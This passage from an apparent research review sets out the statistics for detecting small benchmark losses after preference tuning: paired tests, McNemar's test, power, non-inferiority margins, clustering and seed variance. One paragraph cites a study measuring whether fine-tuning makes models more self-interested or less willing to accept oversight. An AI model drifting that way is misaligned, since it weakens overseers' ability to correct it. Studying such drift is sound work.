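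The same test can still detect a loss in a model that scores 90%, because the score can fall much further. A drop to 87% means a net loss of 420 correct answers out of about 14,000 questions. Fewer answers also change by chance at a high score, because fewer of them are lucky guesses. Under the guessing model that Harmon and colleagues use, lucky guesses account for about 3% of the questions at 90% accuracy and 13% at 60%.

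A saturated test like MMLU mostly covers material that strong models know well. Preference tuning might erode rarer knowledge first, and MMLU scores would not show the loss. A model can also become less sure of a fact before it ranks a wrong option above the right one. The probability of the right option would show this earlier than accuracy does, but preference tuning also makes probabilities more extreme for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A harder test such as MMLU-Pro is more likely to detect these losses.

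### When a format failure is a real cost

Researchers disagree about whether a knowledge test should penalise a missed format. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, scores the letter the model writes. It accepts that this may mix knowledge with instruction following, but argues that following such an instruction is a minimal requirement for a modern model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that keeping to a format is an important ability but argue that it should not affect measurements of knowledge or reasoning. A developer would fix a format problem and a knowledge gap in different ways, so the second position is more useful for measuring capability cost, though format failures still need a separate score.

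How much a change in answer format matters depends on whether a person or software reads the answer. Someone using a chat window loses nothing when the model writes "Sure, the answer is C", and may prefer it. Software that accepts only a single letter would return an error, and a mathematics tool that looks for a number after a fixed marker would reject many of the Selective DPO model's correct solutions. A refusal leaves the user without an answer in either setting.

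Some software also depends on the first token of a model's response. Guo and colleagues found that 12 of AlpacaEval's 44 judge configurations read the probabilities of a fixed set of options. A model that opens with a sentence after preference tuning could become a worse judge in such a configuration, even if its written verdicts stayed the same. Users who control the prompt may be able to fix the problem without retraining by adding a few worked examples or prefilling the start of the response. A company that has built the model into a product with fixed prompts would have to change the product or keep the old checkpoint.

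## How small a loss a given number of questions can detect

An MMLU score depends partly on which questions are in the test, so a one-point fall after preference tuning can be due to chance even if the answer format hasn't changed. A tester who compares the two checkpoints question by question can usually detect a real one-point loss with the full set of 14,042 questions. With 500 questions, only a loss of nearly four points can be detected reliably, and with 100 questions, a loss of about eight. Finding no significant drop on a small test is therefore weak evidence that the tuning did not reduce capability.

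Most of the calculations below use one example, in which the starting checkpoint answers 65% of MMLU questions correctly. The example assumes that tuning changes the answers to 5% of all questions from right to wrong and to 4% from wrong to right, which lowers the score to 64%. It also assumes that each checkpoint always gives the same answer to the same question, as it does under log-probability scoring.

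### The standard error of a score and of a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score then estimates the model's accuracy $p$ on the whole pool. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It differs from $p$ by $1-p$ with probability $p$, and by $-p$ with probability $1-p$, so its variance is

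$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 65% accuracy this is 0.40 points with all of MMLU, 2.1 points with 500 questions and 4.8 points with 100.

The variances of two independent scores add up when one score is subtracted from the other:

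$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

When two scores are near 65%, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of one score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, or 1.1 points for the whole of MMLU, 5.9 for 500 questions and 13.2 for 100. By this calculation, even the full test can't distinguish a one-point loss from chance.

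Readers of published tables are often limited to this precision because they see only the averages. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the Llama 3 report's MMLU scores for nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for 36 comparisons. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, about the size of the losses in the method comparisons.

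### Pairing the answers

The unpaired formula does not account for both checkpoints answering the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and much of this sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference in scores on each question.

Let $d_i$ be 1 if question $i$ goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 if nothing changes. The average of $d_i$ is the loss. In the notation used earlier for forgetting and backward transfer, it equals $F-BT$. Since $d_i^2$ is 1 for every flipped question and 0 for the rest, the average of the squares is $F+BT$. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives

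$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{F+BT-(F-BT)^2}{n}}.$$

In the worked case, the numerator is $0.05+0.04-0.01^2 = 0.0899$. The numerator in the unpaired formula is 0.458, about five times as large. Every column in this table except the first is in percentage points.

| Questions | SE, unpaired | 95% half-width, unpaired | SE, paired | 95% half-width, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
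| 500 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

A one-point loss measured on all of MMLU has a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.5 points, which excludes zero. With 500 questions, the interval runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.6.

Pairing costs nothing beyond keeping the individual answers. Developers who don't want to publish them can still publish the correlation $r$ between the two sets of right and wrong answers, from which anyone can recover the paired standard error:

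$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

The correlation in the worked case is about 0.80. Miller suggests reporting it routinely, alongside the difference and its standard error.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test reaches the same conclusion by counting. Let $b$ be the number of questions that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. If tuning caused no net change, each flipped question was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The number of losses among $b+c$ tosses then has a mean of $(b+c)/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/2$, so the distance from an even split, in standard deviations, is

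$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

On the full test, the worked case has 702 losses and 562 gains. This gives $z = 140/\sqrt{1264} = 3.9$, and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 10,000 tests. The calculation does not use the other 12,778 questions. The paired interval gives almost the same $z$.

With 500 questions, the same rates produce 25 losses and 20 gains, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 55% of the time. Significance at the 5% level would require 30 losses and 15 gains, a net drop of three points. With 100 questions there are only nine flips, and significance would require eight losses and one gain, a net drop of seven points.

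Chandrahas describes evalci, a free Python package that runs this test on a table with one row per question and model. It uses exact coin-toss probabilities when fewer than 25 questions flipped and an approximation otherwise. It also returns an interval for the paired difference and can read the output files of two widely used testing programs. The package puts existing statistical methods in one function, which removes most of the work of reporting a paired comparison.

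### How many questions a one-point loss requires

Before running a test, one can calculate its power, the probability that it will detect a loss of a given size. An observed loss counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of tests, the true loss has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true loss $\delta$ must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. With $V$ as the variance of the difference on one question, Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes

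$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

For the worked case, $V = 0.0899$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which gives about 7,050 questions, half of MMLU. The answer depends heavily on how many questions flip:

| Share of questions that flip | Questions needed to detect a one-point loss |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2,300 |
| 9% (worked case) | 7,050 |
| 23% (typical pair of models) | 17,800 |
| 46% (independent answers) | 35,900 |

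The third row comes from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. As a rule of thumb, the variance of a paired difference was about as large as that of a single score, $p(1-p)$. For a model scoring 65%, this means roughly 23% of questions flip. Detecting a one-point loss would then take more questions than MMLU has. But most of these pairs were separately developed models, and Wang expects less noise in controlled comparisons of similar ones.

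The checkpoints before and after preference tuning should be more alike than a typical pair of models, but few studies have counted the questions that flip between right and wrong. In the corrected counts by Harmon and colleagues, forgetting and backward transfer together affect 15% of questions for Qwen2.5-32B and 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, which includes the effect of SFT, but under 3% for INTELLECT-2, which training barely changed. The assumed 9% lies between these figures, and a tester should replace it with the rate from a pilot run.

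The formula also gives the smallest loss that a test of a given size can detect with 80% power. If 9% of questions flip, that loss is 0.7 points for all of MMLU, 2.6 for 1,000 questions, 3.7 for 500 and 8.1 for 100. Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example where the goal is to detect a three-point difference. Most of the MMLU losses reported for preference tuning are smaller than three points.

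With 500 questions, a true one-point loss would be statistically significant in only about 11% of tests. In about a quarter of such tests, the tuned model would score at least as high as the starting checkpoint. The significant results would also overstate the loss, because an observed loss has to reach about three points, three times the true loss, to be significant.

HumanEval has the same limitation, with only 164 problems. Wang calculates that two typical models at 50% accuracy must differ by 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant. After tuning, one of Kim and colleagues' Llama models solved 12 fewer problems than its starting checkpoint, a loss of 7.3 points. By McNemar's test, this loss is significant only if no more than 37 problems changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse, and we can't work out that number from the averages.

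Miller describes another way to gain precision without more questions, which is to score each question by the probability the model gives the correct option instead of marking the answer 1 or 0. This is risky for measuring the cost of preference tuning, because tuning tends to make probabilities more extreme. In the earlier example, where tuning squares and rescales a well-calibrated model's probabilities, the average score would rise from 34% to 42% even though accuracy had not changed.

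### "No significant drop" and "no cost"

A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no loss and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. With few questions, almost no result would lead to rejection, so a developer could make nearly any preference-tuning method pass by running only 100 questions.

To claim that tuning had no cost, one needs a test that starts from the opposite assumption. In a non-inferiority test, the tester first fixes a margin $\Delta$, the largest loss that would be tolerable, and assumes that the true loss is at least this large. The data must then rule that out. With the paired standard error, and a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the tuned model acceptable, the condition is

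$$\hat L + 1.645\;\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} < \Delta,$$

where $\hat L$ is the observed loss. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only errors in one direction matter here. The left side is the largest loss still compatible with the data, and it equals the upper end of a 90% confidence interval.

Suppose 22 of 500 questions go from right to wrong and 22 go from wrong to right, so about 9% flip and the score doesn't change. The standard error is 1.33 points, and a loss of up to 2.2 points remains possible. This result would pass with a margin of three points but fail with a margin of two. If the same proportions flipped on the whole of MMLU, the largest loss still possible would be about 0.4 points, and a claim of no meaningful loss on MMLU would be well founded.

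The two kinds of test can produce results that seem to conflict. In the worked case, the loss on the full test is one point, which is significant, and the upper bound on the loss is 1.4 points. A developer who had set a margin of two points could correctly report both that tuning lowered the score and that the loss was tolerable.

The number of questions needed depends on the margin. If tuning causes no loss and 9% of questions flip, an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,400 questions with a margin of two points, 5,600 with a margin of one, and 22,200 with a margin of half a point. A small real loss raises these numbers. If the true loss is half a point, a margin of one also takes about 22,200 questions, because the true loss is only half a point below the margin.

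Evaluators have to fix the margin before testing, since afterwards they could choose one that the result satisfies. The margin should also be small compared with the losses that preference tuning usually causes. In the method comparisons, most MMLU changes were under one point, so nearly every model would pass with a two-point margin. Correct guesses also hide part of a model's loss, which is another reason to keep the margin small.

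### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests such as DROP and SQuAD include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

Miller's remedy is to add up the differences within each group $c$ before squaring them:

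$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. If the differences in a group tend to have the same sign, the inner sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the formula gives roughly the ordinary paired result.

Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, but raised it by only a tenth on the reading test RACE-H. These standard errors are for single scores. The correction may be smaller for a paired difference, because the difficulty of a passage partly cancels. The largest losses reported earlier would still exceed the corrected standard error. InstructGPT's SQuAD scores, for example, fell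 by 14 points, and even a tripled standard error would be about two points.

For MMLU, grouping matters most when a tester runs only part of the test. Taking 500 questions from all 57 subjects is very different from taking five complete subjects of 100 questions each. The classical formula for the increase in variance, with $m$ questions per group, is

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Suppose tuning affects subjects slightly differently, so that $\rho$ for the differences is 0.02. With five subjects of 100 questions, the variance is then about three times as large, and the standard error of the paired difference rises from 1.3 to 2.3 points.

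*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

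Correcting the interval afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem if there are few groups. Resampling whole templates, which evalci also offers, raised coverage to 85% with ten templates. On a programming test with tasks from only two code repositories, the same approach reached 53%, because two repositories are too few to estimate how much repositories differ.

A better solution is to fix the mix of subjects. When Qiu drew problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations of subject and difficulty in another mathematics test, ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time. When every draw had the same mix, they covered it 99% of the time. A tester who can run only 500 MMLU questions should therefore draw from every subject in proportion to its size and use the same questions for both checkpoints.

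### Intervals for small tests

The multiplier 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is unreliable below a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

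For a single score $\hat p$ they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With $z=1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a model with 65 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 55.3% to 73.6%, close to the ordinary interval of 55.7% to 74.3%. The choice of interval matters near 0% and 100%. With 98 right answers, the ordinary interval extends to 100.7%, which is impossible, while the Wilson interval stops at 99.4%.

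Paired comparisons run into this problem sooner, because their precision depends on the number of flips. If two similar checkpoints give the same answers to all 100 questions, the paired formula gives a standard error of zero, which seems to show that nothing changed. But if tuning had flipped 3% of all MMLU questions from right to wrong, a random set of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time, so losses of up to three points remain possible.

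Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, and give comparing a model before and after RLHF as an example. Their simulations support the method in general, but draw the two models' accuracies independently from the full range of 0 to 100%. Two checkpoints of one model have nearly equal accuracies and few flips, so the coverage figures may not apply exactly to them. McNemar's exact test handles small numbers of flips without a normal approximation, but doesn't by itself give an interval for the loss.

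These corrections matter little for the full test but are important when measuring a capability cost on a single MMLU subject, since many subjects have between 100 and 200 questions. In the worked case, a four-point fall on a 100-question subject could easily be due to chance.

### Can a carefully chosen hundred questions replace MMLU?

*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) shows that 100 well-chosen questions can estimate a model's MMLU score with an average error of about two points. For a model that scores 65%, 100 random questions would give an average error of nearly four points. The well-chosen set is therefore attractive to developers who test many checkpoints, but an error of two points in each score is larger than most capability losses.

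The method fits a model from educational testing, item response theory, to the answers of several hundred language models that have already taken the full test. In this model, the probability of a right answer depends on the test-taker's abilities, the question's difficulty, and the abilities the question requires. The method then groups similar questions, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the size of the group. Finally, it uses the fitted model to predict the answers to the questions left out.

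Some of the error probably cancels when you compare two checkpoints. If the small set overestimates both scores by two points, the difference is still right. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) therefore tested differences in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*. For each pair of models, they checked whether a small set ranked the two in the same order as the full test, and looked for the smallest gap at which it did so at least 80% of the time.

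With ten MMLU questions, the smallest gap at which two models could be reliably ordered was 20 points for random selection and 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks. Another selection method did much better, but no method could reliably order models less than three points apart. With 500 questions, the smallest gap was two points for both tinyBenchmarks and random selection. From about 250 questions on, careful selection had little advantage over random selection.

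Ranking two models correctly is easier than showing that they differ. A test gets the order right 80% of the time when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, but detecting a significant difference with 80% power requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors. A question set that ranks models two points apart correctly 80% of the time therefore needs a gap of six to seven points to detect a significant difference equally often.

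Neither study compared a model with its own earlier checkpoint, and there are reasons to expect larger errors in that case. A hundred questions spread over 57 subjects leave fewer than two per subject, and each represents about 140 others. The questions are grouped by which ones other models tend to get right together, but forgetting may follow a different pattern. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions and answer complicated ones correctly. The final prediction step could also mark as correct some questions that the model could answer before tuning but no longer can.

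A small set of questions can still detect a large drop, such as the ten-point fall in the Mistral-7B model tuned on harmless answers, but it can't support a claim that tuning lowered the score by less than a point. Log-probability scoring doesn't require the model to write answers, so running the full test on the few checkpoints that matter is usually practical.

### Testing published differences

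In the Llama-3-8B results from Meng and colleagues, the starting score is almost the same as in the worked case. DPO lowered the MMLU score from 64.88% to 64.31%, a loss of 0.57 points. The table gives only averages, and the unpaired interval runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.7, so the loss could be due to chance. If 9% of questions flipped, the paired interval would be a loss of 0.1 to 1.1 points, which would be significant, though not under Wang's rule of thumb. The loss is significant if fewer than about 12% of questions flipped, which anyone with the saved answers could check.

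In these figures, the score is the share of all questions answered correctly. Some testers, including Polo and colleagues, average the 57 subject scores instead. This gives a question in a small subject more weight than one in a large subject, which makes the standard error somewhat larger.

When a score rises, averages alone can support a stronger claim. Qu and colleagues tuned two models with LSC-DPO, and MMLU rose by about half a point on both. Even with the unpaired standard error, the largest losses compatible with these results are about 0.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 0.3 for Qwen3-8B, although they did not set a margin in advance.

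On GSM8K, DPO lowered the score of Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-8B from 46.3% to 38.7%. With 1,319 questions, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, so the interval for the loss runs from 3.8 to 11.4 points. Because the interval excludes zero, chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the loss, and this conclusion requires no assumption about how many answers changed between right and wrong.

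But Gao and colleagues measured a rise on what are very likely the same two models, and that rise is also significant, with an unpaired interval of 0.4 to 8.0 points. More questions would not reconcile the two results, because the standard error covers only chance in the selection of questions, not differences in how the two teams ran the test.

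## Noise from training runs, decoding and repeated comparisons

The tests in the previous section can show that two checkpoints differ, but not that the tuning method causes a loss, because rerunning the method with a different random seed would produce a different checkpoint with its own MMLU score. If the models write out their answers with random decoding, the score of a single checkpoint also varies each time it is tested. Published measurements of how much MMLU scores vary between preference-tuning runs are scarce and cover only a few runs, so a one-point loss in a single run is weak evidence that the method causes a loss.

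### Data noise and prediction noise

Suppose a model samples its answers at random, and let $p_i$ be its probability of answering question $i$ correctly. Wang splits the variance of its marks into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

Data noise arises because questions differ in difficulty, so a different set of questions would give a different score. Prediction noise arises because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest. Its expected accuracy is 65%, and the total variance of its score on a single question is 0.2275, of which 0.0625 is data variance and 0.165 is prediction variance.

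A paired comparison cancels much of the data noise, but not the randomness in the two models' answers. Each model samples independently, so their prediction variances add. Suppose tuning changes the example model's chance of answering each question correctly by ten percentage points, up for half the questions and down for the other half. The data variance of the difference is then only 0.01, while the prediction variance is 0.32.

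Averaging $K$ answers per question divides the prediction variance by $K$ but doesn't change the data variance. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points for one answer per question, 0.9 for ten and 0.5 for a hundred. The standard error can't fall below about 0.4 points without more questions.

Wang found a similar balance in real models. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. On HumanEval, averaging lowered the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. The balance depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. On a test of predicting what short programs do, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both.

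Log-probability scoring involves no sampling, so repeating the test doesn't reduce the paired standard error, which consists entirely of data noise. When models reason before answering, there is prediction noise as well. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose the most probable token, but may not make its scores repeatable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points at temperature zero.

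Averaging also changes what the score measures. This matters for preference tuning, which tends to make a model's answers more alike. In Wang's example, one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another is right 90% of the time. Their averages differ by 30 points, but with enough samples both reach 100% by majority vote. A tuned model could therefore raise its average just by giving its most common answer more often.

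### Why a smooth training curve can mislead

A gap in benchmark scores that persists throughout training can still come from the sample of questions, because every point on the training curve uses the same ones. Developers often trust such gaps. If a sample of 500 MMLU questions happens to include many that tuning makes harder for the model, the tuned model will score too low at every step. At the flip rate assumed in the previous section, the 95% interval for a steady two-point gap would still extend 2.6 points either way.

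Wang illustrates this with two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 programming tasks. One run stayed ahead at every step, but a paired test on single answers gave a $z$ of only 1.7, short of the usual 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised $z$ to 3.5, so the curve had given the right impression. The curve was reliable here because its wobble reveals prediction noise, and data noise was only about a sixth as large. MMLU with log-probability scoring produces little wobble, and a smooth curve there gives almost no information about how the comparison would turn out on new questions.

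### Variation between training runs

Researchers measure variation from training by repeating a run and changing only the random seed. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameter values. The standard deviation of the models' MMLU scores, averaged over points in training, was 0.57 points on standard MMLU and 0.22 points on the text-completion version described earlier.

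Scores on the completion version also rose far more consistently during training. Their rank correlation with training time was 0.95, compared with 0.09 for standard MMLU, on which the models were still near chance. Madaan and colleagues therefore recommend the completion version for experiments early in pretraining. Most models in the preference-tuning comparisons are well past that stage, so this advice may not apply to them.

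Pretraining ten models to measure the noise between runs is expensive, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether the last checkpoints of a single run could be used to estimate it. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they divided the standard deviation of the score over a run's last checkpoints by the mean score. Across benchmarks, this relative spread explained 82% of the variation in initialisation noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise.

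Benchmark scores that fluctuate across the last checkpoints of one run therefore also tend to vary between runs, though not necessarily by the same amount. In preference tuning, estimates from late checkpoints may well understate the variation between runs. A run can be as short as a few hundred updates, and if the learning rate falls towards zero, the last checkpoints are nearly the same model. The method needs checking against repeated preference-tuning runs before anyone relies on it for preference tuning.

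*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) provides one such set of repeated runs with MMLU scores. It introduces SamPO, a version of DPO that compares equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens from the two answers, so that the longer one has no built-in advantage. The researchers ran an iterative version of it three times on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

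| Model | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 63.85 | 75.06 | 22.92 |
| SamPO, first seed | 64.12 | 77.81 | 35.14 |
| SamPO, second seed | 64.04 | 78.01 | 34.41 |
| SamPO, third seed | 63.94 | 77.56 | 34.01 |

The standard deviation across seeds is 0.09 points on MMLU, 0.2 on GSM8K and 0.6 on AlpacaEval 2. These small values are reassuring for this recipe, but three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. For MMLU, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.57 points. All three runs also answered the same questions, so their agreement doesn't show that the small rise in MMLU would recur on new ones.

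Other methods can vary much more. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two runs each of SimPO and KTO, a preference-tuning method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Both runs of each method started from the same SFT model. The SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall, while the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. On one group of 200 questions, the KTO runs scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers. By McNemar's test, that difference is significant if no more than about 43 answers changed between right and wrong, so a test that accounts only for variation between questions could find a significant difference between two runs of the same method. The gap is less surprising because it is the largest of several that the researchers could have noticed.

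Wang found the same problem in pairs of pretrained models that differed only in their seed. On Natural Questions, more of these pairs differed significantly in paired tests than random sampling of questions would produce, while on HellaSwag fewer did.

Results for supervised fine-tuning are also mixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that MMLU scores varied somewhat less across three seeds than cognitive-bias scores did. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and no random decoding, and found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of the 1,000-question test.

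A claim about a method has to include both kinds of uncertainty. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the true loss from run to run, and $S$ the number of runs, all tested on the same questions. The standard error of the average loss is then roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{method}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S}+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2}.$$

In the previous section's worked case, one run lost one point on the full MMLU, with a paired standard error of 0.25. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 0.09, as in the SamPO runs, the standard error barely changes and the method very probably causes a loss. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.56 and the interval extends from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.1. Four runs with the same average loss would narrow the interval to a loss of 0.3 to 1.7 points, which more questions could not do with a single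 run.

When SFT is repeated too, each tuned model should be compared with the SFT model from its own run. This removes any variation from the SFT stage that carries over to both scores. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained models to describe internal activations in words, made this comparison with five seeds. The gains from DPO varied between seeds by much less than the average gain.

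### Running the same checkpoint twice

Testing the starting checkpoint against itself is a simple control for decoding noise. Kaplan (2026) used this control in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of whether fine-tuning makes models more self-interested or less willing to accept oversight. Every model set-up answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero by design.

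Across 40 set-ups, the differences on the self-interest questions averaged 0.6 points, and a typical difference was about 3 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. Ten such cases would have meant that the error bars were too narrow. The control covers only what differs between the two runs. When Kaplan tested the unmodified model on different servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points, so testers should run both checkpoints on the same server with the same software.

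For MMLU, the tester would run the starting checkpoint twice with the settings planned for the real comparison and count the questions that switch between right and wrong. Almost none should switch under log-probability scoring. Many may switch with random decoding, which affects any count of forgetting, including the one by Harmon and colleagues, whose models sampled their answers. Their correction allows for guessing among four options but doesn't measure how often a model's answers change between runs.

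Running both checkpoints twice gives a more exact correction. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances of a right answer to question $i$ before and after tuning, and let $R_{\text{pre}}$ and $R_{\text{post}}$ be the shares of questions whose mark changes when each checkpoint runs again. A question goes from right to wrong with probability $p_i(1-q_i)$ and from wrong to right with probability $q_i(1-p_i)$. Between two runs of the starting checkpoint, its mark changes with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Subtracting the average of the two self-comparisons leaves

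$$F+BT-\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{pre}}+R_{\text{post}}\big)=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2.$$

The right side is zero if tuning changed no probabilities. In the earlier example, where every probability moved by ten percentage points, 33% of questions would flip between the checkpoints. But 32% would flip on average between two runs of the same checkpoint, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting and backward transfer would be decoding noise.

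Testing only the starting checkpoint takes less compute but is less accurate, because the tuned model may answer more consistently. The excess also includes any change in probability, so it can rise without any forgetting, as when a model goes from answering correctly 80% of the time to always answering correctly.

### Variation from prompts and judges

Reruns leave the wording of the prompt unchanged, and on preference benchmarks they usually leave the judge unchanged too. Messing treats these choices as further sources of error. For a score based on $N$ questions, $V$ prompt wordings and $M$ judges, the main terms of the variance are

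$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}.$$

Adding questions shrinks only the first term. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. With one judge and one prompt, nominal 95% intervals for comparisons of Chatbot Arena answers contained the target value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, because the intervals had narrowed around the result from that one judge.

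The understatement is much smaller on MMLU, which has no judge. In an analysis of 200 MMLU questions, differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance and prompt wording for under 3%. Accuracy still ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, a spread as large as many reported capability losses. Using the same wording for both checkpoints cancels only the part of the effect they share, so some of it remains if tuning changes how the model reacts to that wording.

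Messing found that, with a fixed budget, repeating each MMLU question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding questions first and then prompt wordings. Messing was estimating a single model's score, where the difficulty of the questions matters most. In a paired comparison, much of that difficulty cancels and repeated answers become more useful, so this result does not necessarily contradict Wang's advice to average several answers.

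### Fifty-seven subject tests

After finding little change in the overall score, a developer may look for losses in single subjects. If tuning changed nothing and each of the 57 subject tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is $57\times0.05=2.85$. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{57}$, or about 95%. About half of the false alarms would look like losses, so one significant result is not enough to show that tuning reduced performance in a subject such as virology.

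The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subject's p-value must be below 0.09%. Few subjects have enough questions to meet that threshold. With 100 questions and nine flips, even nine losses and no gains would occur by chance 0.4% of the time, which is still above it. A developer who cares about medicine should therefore name the medical subjects in advance and test them together.

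Another option is to treat the first result as tentative and test it on new questions. Kaplan did this after a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour suggested a drop of about 18 points in one of them. On the new questions, the drop was 12 points. Kaplan notes that researchers should expect some shrinkage when they choose a measure because it showed a large effect.

### Picking the best checkpoint

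The same shrinkage affects checkpoints. Suppose a developer saves $K$ checkpoints, tests them all on MMLU, and reports the highest score. If their true accuracies are equal, the winner is the one with the luckiest errors. Messing gives the expected overstatement as

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\;\sigma,$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. For ten checkpoints the first factor is about 1.54. If 9% of answers differ between any two of them, the best score on 500 questions will be about 1.5 points too high, enough to hide a real one-point loss. On all of MMLU the overstatement is about 0.3 points.

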